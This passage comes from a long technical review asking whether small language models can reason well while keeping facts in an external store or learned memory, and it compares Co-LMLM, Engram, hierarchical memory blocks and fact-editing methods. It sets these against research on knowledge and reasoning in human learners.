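The differences on PopQA and SimpleQA are far larger than the statistical uncertainty, which is less than 3 points either way. Going from 135 million to 360 million weights hardly changed Co-LMLM's score on PopQA. Adding the web pages hardly changed its score on SimpleQA, but raised the language understanding scores of both Co-LMLM and its twin by more than 13 points. This pattern also fits the proposal well, because scores on rare facts depended mostly on the store and general skills depended mostly on the training text.

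Co-LMLM's accuracy is still low. Only about a third of the claims in the biographies it wrote could be verified, and it got almost four out of five SimpleQA questions wrong. On T-REx, a test in which the model completes a factual sentence, the Wikipedia-trained model with 360 million weights scored 47.4 against its twin's 46.3, a difference within the margin of error. Accuracy is low partly because the model does not always open a lookup when it needs one.

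The equal scores for language understanding are only partly reassuring. The models trained on Wikipedia alone scored little better than guessing, so they had little ability for the lookups to damage. The web-trained pair is a better test, and its results were mixed. Co-LMLM was 2.3 points ahead on common-sense questions and 2.3 points behind on elementary science. None of the five tests requires a long chain of reasoning. The group sensibly left out tests on which models of this size score close to chance, but those are also the harder ones.

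Zhao and colleagues found the same general pattern in 2025. Their largest model, with 382 million weights, scored 31.9 on biographies, compared with 14.0 for its twin and 34.0 for Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. When the subject was the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the twin described a pop singer's first album, while the lookup-trained model gave his position, national team, birthplace and birth date, each from the store.

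Scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. The 2025 model scored 50.8 on PopQA, about the same as the best Co-LMLM, but Zhao and colleagues had rewritten the questions as sentences to complete, which is easier for a model that hasn't been trained to answer questions. Feldman and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 method with better annotations, more than twice as much usable text, and Co-LMLM's network and training schedule. With 360 million weights, the rebuilt model scored 26.6 on PopQA and 5.6 on SimpleQA, compared with 46.5 and 21.2 for Co-LMLM.

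### Comparisons with larger models

Feldman and colleagues note that a SimpleQA score of 21.7 is in line with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took the scores of those two models from a public leaderboard. The result is striking for a model with 360 million weights, but that model has a store, while the other two answer from their weights alone. Li found that scores on tests including SimpleQA closely follow a model's size, and a store is a way around that limit. The result shows how much a store can add to a tiny model, but not that the tiny model matches the larger ones in anything else. The larger models could also use a search tool.

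A fairer opponent is an ordinary small model with retrieval. Feldman and colleagues gave the web-trained twin four 100-word passages from Wikipedia for each question, chosen by keyword search:

| Model, 360M weights, web-trained | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twin | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary twin with retrieved passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
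| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with retrieved passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Retrieval alone closes most of the gap on SimpleQA. It beats Co-LMLM on TriviaQA, and by a wide margin on T-REx, where a keyword search can often find the original sentence because the test sentences come from Wikipedia. Co-LMLM is clearly better on PopQA's rare entities, and it adds only a few words to the context for each fact, instead of 400. Using both gave the best result on every test, and the group recommends the combination. So anyone who only wants a small model to answer factual questions can get much of the benefit from ordinary retrieval, without a new way of training. The stronger reason to train with lookups is to keep facts out of the weights, which lets people remove a fact by deleting its entry.

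### What the store costs

A small model and its large store take up a lot of space together. The release page for lil-lab's web-trained model, *CoLMLM-360M-FW*, includes instructions to download a search index along with it. The model's weights, at 2 bytes each, take up about 0.7 gigabytes.

The Wikipedia store has 240 million entries. Feldman and colleagues compress each key of 960 numbers to 240 bytes, a quarter of a byte per number, so the keys together take about 58 gigabytes. They also built a store of 2.2 billion entries from all of the Wikipedia and web text they had trained on. At 240 bytes each, its keys would take 528 gigabytes, so they compressed each key to 96 bytes to fit them all in memory. The compressed keys take about 211 gigabytes, roughly 300 times the size of the weights, not counting the text of the facts.

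On 895 web documents that the model had not seen, the bigger store gave a much lower perplexity than the Wikipedia store. With the bigger store, the model also beat SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size that had trained on 4 trillion tokens, including those documents. On the Wikipedia test, where the extra entries could not be expected to help, perplexity rose only slightly, so having nine times as many entries did not seriously impair the search.

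A fact can take less space in a model's weights than in a store. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the 9 bits of a founding year would occupy 4.5 weights, or 9 bytes at 16 bits per weight, less than a tenth of the 96 bytes for a key. But a store saves money on training, because it needs only one mention of a fact, while a model reaches that density only after seeing each fact about a thousand times. A store also saves money on memory, because it can sit in cheaper memory than the weights. The software reads the store only when the model opens a lookup, whereas the weights take part in the computation of every token.

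### Limits of scale

Feldman and colleagues describe both their models and their training data as modest in size. Their largest model has about a third of the billion weights that Karpathy guessed a cognitive core would need. It was trained on 90 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 15 trillion used for Llama 3. They argue that the method should scale, because it differs only slightly from ordinary training after the annotation step, and because their annotators could process hundreds of billions of tokens at a fairly modest cost. Nobody has yet tested it at a larger scale. The paper's factual tests also mostly cover the kind of knowledge found in Wikipedia.

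The models have also not had the later training that turns a text-continuing model into an assistant that follows instructions and works through problems. For Co-LMLM, this training could make lookups less reliable. The keys in its store are computed from the model's internal numbers, which further training changes, so the model's queries may no longer land near the right entries. Recomputing 2.2 billion keys after every round of training would take a lot of computation, and the group lists adapting the store to a changed model as an open problem. The 2025 design is less exposed to this problem because its queries are written in words and a separate, unchanging model computes the search vectors.

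## The case that good reasoning needs knowledge in the weights

Co-LMLM matched its ordinary counterpart on tests of language understanding that didn't require long chains of reasoning. Sceptics expect a reasoning core to fall behind on problems that do, because they think reasoning depends on stored knowledge far more than proponents allow. They draw on evidence from language models and on a much older argument about how people learn.

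### Why a small model might reason badly

Sean Goedecke, who writes about software and AI, set out the sceptical case in the 2025 essay *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* Goedecke has some sympathy for the idea of small reasoning models, since a phone searching an inbox for the most important email doesn't need weights that store facts about the kings of England, but raises three objections.

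One argument is based on how people learn to reason. They pick up a technique from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after much practice. Goedecke suspects that the technique may depend on those examples, so that a model stripped of what it knows about them would lose the technique too. A medical student, for instance, learns to weigh competing diagnoses by working through particular patients, and the skill might not survive if the student forgot the diseases.

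This objection applies to some designs more than others. Karpathy would train a core on text filtered for how well it teaches thinking, and too strict a filter would remove the examples. A model trained to look facts up still reads all of them, including names and dates, so it could learn a technique from a case without storing the details, unless the technique still depends on them.

Goedecke also doubts that a small model has room for the concepts that reasoning needs. The essay cites Anthropic research in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger model also had recognizable patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs such broad concepts, and they need many weights, a core with a billion weights would reason poorly no matter how few facts it stored. But the larger model would also have learned more about the world, so either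 its size or its knowledge could explain the difference. The essay also contains some evidence against a strict size limit. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored about 44 percent on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, and a much later model with 3 billion weights scored about 65 percent.

The last objection is that people will want the larger model anyway. Small models had already overtaken GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but Goedecke called them "mostly toys" because the large companies' models did so much better at any given job. That remark is out of date. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight model that can reason in several steps and call tools, compressed to 3.9 gigabytes to fit on an iPhone 17 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* covers 39 models that fit in 8 gigabytes of memory, and its tests include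 tool use, graduate-level science and mathematics.

People may still prefer larger models, since those have improved too, but this prediction about demand would hold even if a small model could reason perfectly well without stored facts. Bonsai does not prove that a small model can, because it is a compressed version of Qwen3.6 27B, which learned its facts in the usual way.

### Why looking things up takes knowledge

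Educators had a similar dispute long before language models existed. Many in America held that children should learn general skills, such as analysis and problem solving, and could look up facts when they needed them. E. D. Hirsch (2000), who founded the Core Knowledge Foundation to promote a curriculum rich in facts, argues against this view in *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... or Can You?*. He argues that looking something up works well only for people who already know a good deal about it.

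One piece of evidence is a 1987 study in which the psychologists George Miller and Patricia Gildea watched children use dictionaries. By the time the children had found a word and worked out its definition, they had usually forgotten the context in which they had read it. After reading that to stimulate is to stir up, they wrote sentences such as "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup". Hirsch also cites an estimate that readers must already know about 95 percent of the words in a passage to understand it.

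An encyclopedia entry on planets illustrates the problem. It explains that the term sometimes includes asteroids but excludes comets and meteoroids. This helps a reader who was unsure about asteroids, but someone who doesn't know what a planet is probably doesn't know what an asteroid is either. The entry also mentions "another star", which will confuse anyone who doesn't know that the sun is a star.

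The psychologist Daniel Willingham explained the mechanism in *How Knowledge Helps*, a 2006 article republished on the education website Reading Rockets. People think in working memory, which holds only about seven items. After reading the 16 letters CN NFB ICB SCI ANC AA once, most people can recall about seven. The same letters are easy to remember as CNN FBI CBS CIA NCAA, because a reader who knows the abbreviations has only five items to hold. Psychologists call this chunking, and it leaves room in working memory for solving the problem. An algebra student who knows that a(b + c) = ab + ac can apply the rule in one step, while a student who doesn't has to test it with numbers and may lose track of the problem.

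Readers also use knowledge to fill in what writers leave out. In one of Willingham's examples, a man's face falls as he looks down at his belly. He has an invitation that specifies black tie, and he last wore his tuxedo at his wedding 20 years ago. Readers see at once, without being told, that the tuxedo may not fit. They don't notice that anything was missing, so they would have no reason to look it up.

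*Rediscovering Knowledge as the Key to Reading* (Willingham and Hirsch, 2026) describes a study of children who entered lotteries for places at Colorado schools that followed a detailed, fact-rich sequence of topics. Attending one of these schools raised their reading scores on state tests by about 16 percentile points. Willingham and Hirsch call knowledge necessary for reading but not sufficient, since children must also learn to decode words fluently. The best evidence on reasoning in the 2006 article is a review of 40 experiments on teaching scientific problem solving. Lessons that built students' knowledge worked, while lessons in problem-solving strategy had little or no effect.

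### Baseball and chess

The most cited study in this debate is Recht and Leslie's *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988). They gave all 624 seventh and eighth graders at a Wisconsin school a test of baseball knowledge and chose 64 of them for four groups of 16, one for each combination of good or poor reading comprehension and high or low knowledge of baseball. The students read a 625-word account of half an inning in five parts. After each part they moved wooden players around a model field to show what had happened, then retold it in words.

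| Group | Correct moves (out of 40) | Ideas retold (out of 197) |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high baseball knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 |
| Poor readers, high baseball knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 |
| Good readers, low baseball knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers, low baseball knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 |

Poor readers who knew baseball retold about two-thirds more than good readers who didn't. Reading ability had no statistically significant effect, and Recht and Leslie concluded that knowledge could make up for poor reading.

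In *Some context on context*, Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020) reject that conclusion. The good readers scored higher at both levels of knowledge, and groups of 16 were too small to show whether that difference was real. The study also left out students with weak vocabularies, so the poor readers were not very poor. It therefore can't show that knowledge matters more than reading skill, but it does show that knowledge of the subject made a large difference, which is enough for the sceptics' argument.

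Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied only three players: a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They showed each player a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. For positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were on random squares, the master did no better than the others. They concluded that the master had an ordinary short-term memory but recognized familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as a single item.

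Later work found that experts do have an advantage with random material. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for missing studies with weak results. This still fits the original explanation, because some familiar patterns turn up by chance even in a shuffled chess position.

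Chase and Simon also describe an earlier finding by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot that concerns reasoning more directly than memory for positions does. Masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but they consider better ones. Willingham cites a comparison of normal tournaments with blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz leaves little time for deliberate calculation, yet the relative ratings of top players hardly changed. If other kinds of reasoning resemble chess, a model without the right patterns might reason carefully about the wrong options.

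Specific knowledge matters even among experts. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, chess players perform about one standard deviation better in the openings they specialize in, and a grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening plays only at the level of a master, which is still very strong.

### Four separate claims

Sceptics argue that a model needs stored knowledge to learn to reason, to notice that it lacks a fact, to write a useful query, and to judge what the store returns. Any of these four claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

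The examples Goedecke's argument depends on and the 40 classroom experiments concern learning to reason. The claim that good reasoning needs knowledge in the weights would be seriously weakened if a model trained to look facts up matched a capable, otherwise identical model trained the ordinary way on hard problems with many steps, when the question included every fact needed. Experiments that remove facts from a finished model instead test whether it still needs those facts to use a skill it has already learned.

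The most relevant study on noticing a gap is *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (Miyake and Norman, 1978). Miyake and Norman recruited 60 students who knew nothing about computers and gave half of them a short lesson on a text editor. Everyone then read an easy or hard manual for another editor and asked questions aloud. With the easy manual, the untrained students asked about 15 concepts on average and the trained students about six. With the hard manual, the untrained students asked about 12.5 and the trained students about 15. The trained students' lead on the hard manual was statistically significant after adjusting for how talkative each person was. This supports the claim only weakly, because untrained students with the hard manual still knew they were missing a great deal.

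A language model could be worse off, because it may continue with a plausible guess and show no sign of confusion. Extra knowledge does not reliably prevent this, since large models invented founding years in Li's test. The claim would be wrong if a model with few stored facts looked things up when it needed to as reliably as a model with many, including on subjects that were rare in its training text.

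Writing the right query can be harder than noticing that one is needed. Willingham describes an experiment in which physics novices sorted problems by what they depicted, such as springs or inclined planes, while experts sorted them by the law that solved them, such as conservation of energy. A novice with a search engine would probably look up inclined planes. Willingham also gives a puzzle about a Himalayan tea ceremony, in which a host and two guests may hand tasks to one another only under elaborate rules. The puzzle is a disguised version of the Tower of Hanoi, in which rings are moved between pegs. Searching for that name would turn up the solution, but nothing in the tea ceremony puzzle suggests the name.

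Researchers could test this claim by giving a small model and a large one the same document store, then having the small model answer from the documents the large model's queries found. If the small model's scores did not rise, its own queries were already good enough.

The children who misused the dictionary found the right entry but could not judge what it meant. In *The Memory Paradox*, Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) extend this concern to people who use AI, arguing that they need strong mental models of a subject to evaluate what the AI produces. They contrast knowing that one can ask an AI about photosynthesis with remembering how plants turn sunlight into energy.

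Stored knowledge can also make people worse judges of what they read. *Learning New Information from Text*, a 1982 reading study, found that average and poor readers learned entirely new information more easily than they corrected mistaken beliefs. When the text contradicted their beliefs, they answered from their beliefs. A model that stores few facts would have fewer mistaken ones to conflict with what it looks up. Researchers could settle whether stored knowledge helps or hurts models' judgment by giving them a mix of correct, irrelevant and false passages and counting how many bad ones each model rejects. Even an expert may need a second source to check an isolated fact such as a founding year.

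### How far the comparison with people carries

Much of the argument about people depends on their small working memory, which holds three or four new items according to research Hirsch cites. A model's context can hold many thousands of tokens. A child who consults a dictionary may forget the original sentence, but a model still has it in context. A model could also quote the passage that students in the baseball study had to retell from memory.

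Chase and Simon ran a second task, closer to a model's situation, in which players copied a chess position onto another board while the original stayed in view. Knowledge made the master somewhat faster, taking 2.8 seconds on average to look back and place the next piece, against the beginner's 3.5. But it hardly changed how much the players took in at a time, since both placed about two pieces per glance. This doesn't refute de Groot's finding, because a beginner with a clear view of the board still doesn't know which moves are worth considering.

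A large context also doesn't supply what a writer left out unless someone adds it. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn describe a 1972 experiment in which people heard a baffling passage about balloons, a wire and a string that might break. Those who saw a picture of the scene before listening understood and remembered the passage better, while seeing it afterwards did not help as much. This result supports lookup, because a small addition to the context substituted for prior knowledge. But the experimenters chose the picture, and the listeners could not have known to ask for it.

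Many of the human examples involve knowledge that proponents would keep in the weights anyway, as Karpathy has conceded. The tuxedo story requires knowing that people gain weight, and no one proposes moving that to an external store. Reading Rockets cites a 2019 finding by O'Reilly and colleagues that knowledge helps comprehension only above a certain threshold. That suggests a reasoning core also needs some minimum amount of knowledge, although a study of students can't show how much.

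The chess master's results are some evidence that very specific facts matter less. In an additional test, the master recognized four of nine positions as coming from particular known games, but rebuilt those four only slightly more accurately than the rest (83 percent correct against 79). Identifying the game added little to what the master already saw in the arrangement of the pieces.

Patterns like these are difficult for the proposal because they are neither common knowledge nor facts that a model could look up by name. Willingham cites an estimate that the best chess players know between 10,000 and 300,000 of them. A rough calculation suggests that a small model would have room. There are 12 kinds of chess piece, counting color, and 64 squares, so recording one piece and its position takes log₂ 768, or about 9.6 bits. A pattern of five pieces takes about 48 bits, and 300,000 patterns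 take about 14 million bits. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, they would need about 7 million weights, less than 1 percent of a billion-weight core. The calculation leaves out the moves that each pattern suggests, which make the pattern useful. A core would also need a similar stock of patterns for medicine, law and every other field in which people expected it to reason well.

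## The case for a separate memory inside the model

Advocates of a learned memory module would keep facts inside the model, in a large set of weights. The model would use only a small part of those weights for any piece of text. Because the module's entries are numbers learned in training, it could also hold patterns that have no names to search for, such as those a chess master recognizes.

The facts still take up weights, as they must by Li's arithmetic, but the rarely used ones can be kept in cheaper memory or on disk, like the entries of a store. Unlike Co-LMLM, a memory module trains on unmarked text with the ordinary next-token loss, so it stores whatever helps prediction, whether or not it is a fact. It also needs no search through millions of entries. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) add that a store of raw text compresses knowledge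 poorly and is hard to extend to the huge collections that models train on.

### How Engram finds and uses an entry

Cheng and colleagues designed Engram to save a model the work of recognizing names. They cite an experiment on the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", in which researchers translated a model's internal state at the word "Wales" into text, layer by layer. In the first three layers, the state represented a country. In the fourth it represented a royal title, in the fifth the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and only in the sixth Diana. A network works through its layers in order, so the layers it uses to assemble a name are not available for anything else.

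Engram replaces this assembly with table lookups. At every token, it uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as keys. It first ignores differences such as capital letters, which reduces the vocabulary by 23 percent, to about 99,000 tokens. That still leaves almost 10 billion possible pairs and about a million billion triples, far more than a table could hold. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any sequence of tokens into a row number. Unrelated phrases sometimes get the same row, so Engram has eight tables for each phrase length, each with its own hash function. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost always have separate rows in the others.

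The software joins the rows it fetches into one list of numbers, e. The network multiplies e by two trained matrices to get a key k and a value v, and compares the key with its own hidden state h:

α = σ(h · k / √d),

where d is the length of the two vectors, which the network first rescales to a standard size, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network then adds α · v to its hidden state. If the fetched rows do not suit the context, perhaps because the phrase is ambiguous or because another phrase shares a row, h and k point in opposing directions and α falls toward 0.

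In the main experiments, Engram sits at layers 2 and 15 of a 30-layer network. Cheng and colleagues tried every position in a smaller, 12-layer model and found that layer 2 was the best single position. By then the hidden state includes some information from the surrounding words, which the gate needs, and most of the layers are still to come.

Training uses the error in predicting the next token to adjust the rows that the current text has fetched, and leaves the other rows unchanged. Over many documents, the rows for a name come to hold whatever helps the network predict the text around that name.

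The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the software can compute them and start fetching the rows before the network reaches the layer that needs them. When Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion weights in a computer's ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor, the model produced text at most 2.8 percent more slowly. Co-LMLM cannot start its search this early, because it searches with a hidden state that the network must compute first.

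### What the tables did for reasoning

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The comparison model had 26.7 billion weights. To make the Engram version, they removed 17 of that model's 72 selectable experts and used the 5.7 billion weights this freed for tables. Both models trained on the same 262 billion tokens and used 3.8 billion weights per token. A third model had the smaller set of experts and larger tables, totaling 39.5 billion weights.

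| Test | What it mostly measures | No tables, 26.7B | Engram, 26.7B | Engram, 39.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | facts about little-known subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU | school and university subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
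| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

At equal size, scores improved most on the reasoning puzzles and hardly at all on the obscure facts. The tables therefore seem to do more than add room for facts. The pattern also fits Li's finding that knowledge of obscure facts rises with a model's total size, which had not changed. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to the layers that Engram frees. They compared how the two models represented named entities and found that layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled roughly layer 12 of the other. This shows that Engram recognizes names in earlier layers, but it doesn't show that the network uses the freed layers to reason.

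Tables cannot fully replace computation. In models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion weights, Cheng and colleagues varied how they split the weights not used for any given token between tables and experts. The models did best with 20 to 25 percent of those weights in tables. With about 60 percent in tables, they did no better than models without tables.

The gains may also depend on training the network and its tables together. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added similar memories to existing models with 7 and 8 billion weights and tested them on biology and chemistry problems. In the smaller model, accuracy rose from 46 to 53 percent on questions about laboratory protocols but fell from 63 to 56 percent on a test of understanding molecules. The molecule scores varied by several points between runs, so the loss is less certain than the gain. They concluded that the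 memory fixed some errors and caused others, and they built a router to turn it on or off for each question.

### Engram in released models

DeepSeek put Engram into a released model in September 2026. The company's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model with 196 billion weights in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. The model uses 16 billion of those 552 billion for each token it writes. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar memory in a single layer. Its designers report in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that spreading the same number of memory weights over several layers brought no consistent benefit.

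Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, tested what these tables hold by setting every number in them to zero. DeepSeek's model lost 36.8 of its 52.4 points on PopQA, and Qwen's lost 12.9 of 39.6. The answers remained well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. Much of the DeepSeek model's factual knowledge therefore sits in the tables, but the rest of the network holds facts too, since the model kept 30 percent of its score.

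One of Chen and colleagues' examples is the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" The gate was almost closed at the word "The", at 0.035. It rose to between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers", and the model output the correct answer, Anthony Burgess. When they compressed the tables from about 8 bits per number to about 1, the model output Ellen Gilchrist instead. This compression lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA's subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers and by 1.5 points on the quarter with the most. Compression to about 3 bits per number lowered the score very little, and would shrink the model's tables from 203 gigabytes to roughly 78.

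### Fetching a block of weights for each question

Pouransari and colleagues at Apple designed a memory for phones and other small devices. They observe that a model with 2 billion weights keeps Albert Einstein's birthday in its working memory at all times, even while it acts as a personal assistant. In their design, a small core called the anchor model stays loaded and fetches a few blocks of extra weights to suit each question.

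To decide what goes in each block, the researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic. A small existing model turned each document into a vector, and a standard algorithm divided the vectors into 16 clusters, each of those into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels. Each cluster can have its own block, but in the main experiments only those in the top three levels did, which makes 16 broad blocks, 256 narrower ones and 4,096 narrower still. For a new question, the software computes a vector from the wording and follows the nearest clusters down the levels. It then adds one block from each of those three levels to the core's feed-forward layers, the parts of a network that earlier research linked most closely to stored facts.

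Each training document changes only the core and the blocks on its own path. In an ordinary model, every document changes every weight, so later text on other subjects can overwrite a fact that rarely appears in training. A third-level block trains only on documents about one narrow topic, which protects what it has learned. The clustering assigns whole documents to paths, so nobody has to mark individual facts.

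Pouransari and colleagues averaged the models' scores on seven tests that require specific knowledge, including TriviaQA. To separate the effect of fetching from the effect of size, they also gave each core a generic block that had as many weights as the fetched blocks but stayed the same for every question.

| Core | Weights fetched per question | Weights in all blocks | Core alone | With generic block | With fetched blocks |
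|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 18 million | 4.6 billion | 34.1 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| 410 million | 50 million | 12.7 billion | 40.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 153 million | 21.1 billion | 49.7 | 51.3 | 54.9 |

With fetched blocks, the smallest core almost matched an ordinary model with 410 million weights. A 410-million-weight model trained for as long without blocks scored 41.1, so longer training does not explain the gains. The blocks helped most with rare facts. For the fifth of chemical elements that appear least often in the training text, the largest core gave the right atomic number 17 percent of the time on its own and 83 percent of the time with its blocks.

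Moving rare facts out may also help the core itself. On tests of common knowledge, the 410-million-weight core with its generic block scored 55.5, against 53.2 for the ordinary model trained for as long. Some of that difference may come from the generic block's 50 million extra weights. Pouransari and colleagues left improving the core's reasoning for later work.

The researchers also compared fetched blocks with ordinary retrieval. For the largest core, passages from Wikipedia raised the specific-knowledge score from 46.9 to 49.2, and fetched blocks raised it to 52.4. The passages required 70 percent more computation and the blocks about 10 percent more, but the blocks took up 42 gigabytes of storage, compared with 21 for the Wikipedia collection. The retrieval system was simple, and a better one might have closed the gap. The cores had also not been trained to follow instructions. For the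 middle-sized core, blocks and passages together did better than either alone.

### Adding a writable store to a learned memory

Some designers combine learned memory with a readable store. In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) left an existing model unchanged and attached two learned memories trained to imitate the predictions of a model with retrieval. A small router decides at each token how much to rely on the model and on each memory. Because a learned memory can't take in a new or corrected fact without further training or rebuilding, new facts go into a separate store as questions and answers, each with a record of its source. The system copies a stored answer when a further check accepts it. The whole system improved average scores on factual questions by 15.6 percent with one base model and 10.9 percent with another, and began its answers about three times sooner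 than systems with ordinary retrieval. For these tests, however, the store held question-and-answer pairs from the benchmarks' own training sets, more convenient material than most users would have.

### What a learned memory gives up

A learned memory can be very large and takes little computation to consult, but nobody can read it. For each token of "Pianoplayers", each of the two Engram layers in DeepSeek's model fetches 24 rows of 256 numbers. None of these rows contains the name Anthony Burgess, which emerges only after the rest of the network has processed the numbers. Nobody can trace a row to a source either, because its values result from many small adjustments, made in response to every document that contained the phrase or any other phrase that uses the same row. A Co-LMLM entry, by contrast, is a line of text that a person can check against the article it came from.

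Correcting a single fact by hand is impossible for the same reasons, but a program can do it. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of changing Alex's employer from Lab M to Lab N. The model uses the row for "of Alex" when a text mentions "the employer of Alex", but also when it mentions "the mother of Alex", and a question worded differently may not use that row at all. The program therefore has the model write several versions of the request and works out what change in the memory's contribution would make the model answer "Lab N" to all of them. It then calculates one adjustment for each row involved, across a whole batch of corrections. Changes to rows for short or common phrases get a higher penalty, because more unrelated text depends on those rows.

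After 2,000 such corrections, the model gave the new answer 99.5 percent of the time, and 97.0 percent when Cai and colleagues reworded the question. The best earlier method reached 67.1 percent on reworded questions. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8 to 85.2 percent, and after 5,000 corrections the model kept over 96 percent of its score on six general tasks. Cai and colleagues ran these experiments on one model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, and have not shown the same results for DeepSeek's gated tables. *STEM* (2026) describes a memory with a separate entry for each token. Its designers say this makes editing even simpler, since an editor knows which token an entry belongs to. With either kind of memory, the editor must already know which fact is wrong, and there is no list of stored facts to check.

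Pouransari and colleagues suggest working with whole blocks instead. Each block learns only from the documents in its cluster, so a developer could delete a block to remove what it learned from them, or let only some users load it. They tested this on the atomic numbers with the 410-million-weight core, and accuracy fell from 70 to 20 percent when they blocked the one-sixteenth of the memory that best matched the questions.

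They call this result preliminary. It does show that much of the knowledge was in the blocked part, but some of it survived elsewhere. Blocking a sixteenth of the memory is also a large loss for removing one table of numbers, and they do not report what other knowledge the model lost. The memory is clustered by topic, so a block that holds one unwanted fact will usually hold many harmless ones from similar documents.

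## What happens to reasoning when stored facts are taken away

An ordinary model stores facts in the same weights as everything else, so researchers who want to remove the facts and test whether the model can still reason must first work out what to cut. Such an experiment tests only whether a trained model still needs its facts to reason, not whether it could have learned to reason without them.

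### Finding the weights that few texts use

The most direct experiment comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used curvature to look for the parts of a model that only a few texts depend on. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the model's weights shift slightly in a given direction, with many weights changing together in fixed proportions.

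Reciting a memorized passage depends on an exact setting of the weights, so some directions have very high curvature for that passage. Averaged over a lot of text, these directions have low curvature, because each memorized passage depends on its own directions, which matter little to other text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one token in a million and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every token. Their averages are 0.0001 and 1, so the direction that serves the memorized passage looks almost flat compared with the one that matters for all text.

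A complete table of curvatures for 7 billion weights would have 7 billion rows and as many columns, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the list of numbers a that entered it and the gradient g at its output, which measures how the loss would respond to a change there. They then averaged the products of these lists into two much smaller tables:

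A = average of a aᵀ, and G = average of g gᵀ.

Each eigenvector vⱼ of A is a pattern of input, and its eigenvalue μⱼ measures how strongly that pattern occurs in the text. Each eigenvector uᵢ of G is a pattern of output, and its eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the loss reacts to it. The weight matrix is then a sum of simple pieces,

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ,

and the curvature of each piece is approximately λᵢμⱼ. A piece is flat if its input pattern is rare or weak, or if the loss hardly reacts to its output.

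The researchers applied this to the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2. Its training text is public, so they could find passages that it had memorized. In one layer, the flattest half of the input patterns responded 23 percent more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to other text than to memorized passages.

They then edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32. In two of the three matrices in each layer's feed-forward part, they kept just enough of the most curved pieces to account for 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They needed examples of memorized passages to choose which layers to edit, but not to decide which pieces to cut.

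### What the edited model could still do

| Kind of task | Share of the original score kept | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA from the weights alone | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
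| Memorized passages | 3–16% | exact recital of the next 48 tokens | 99.9 | 3.4 |

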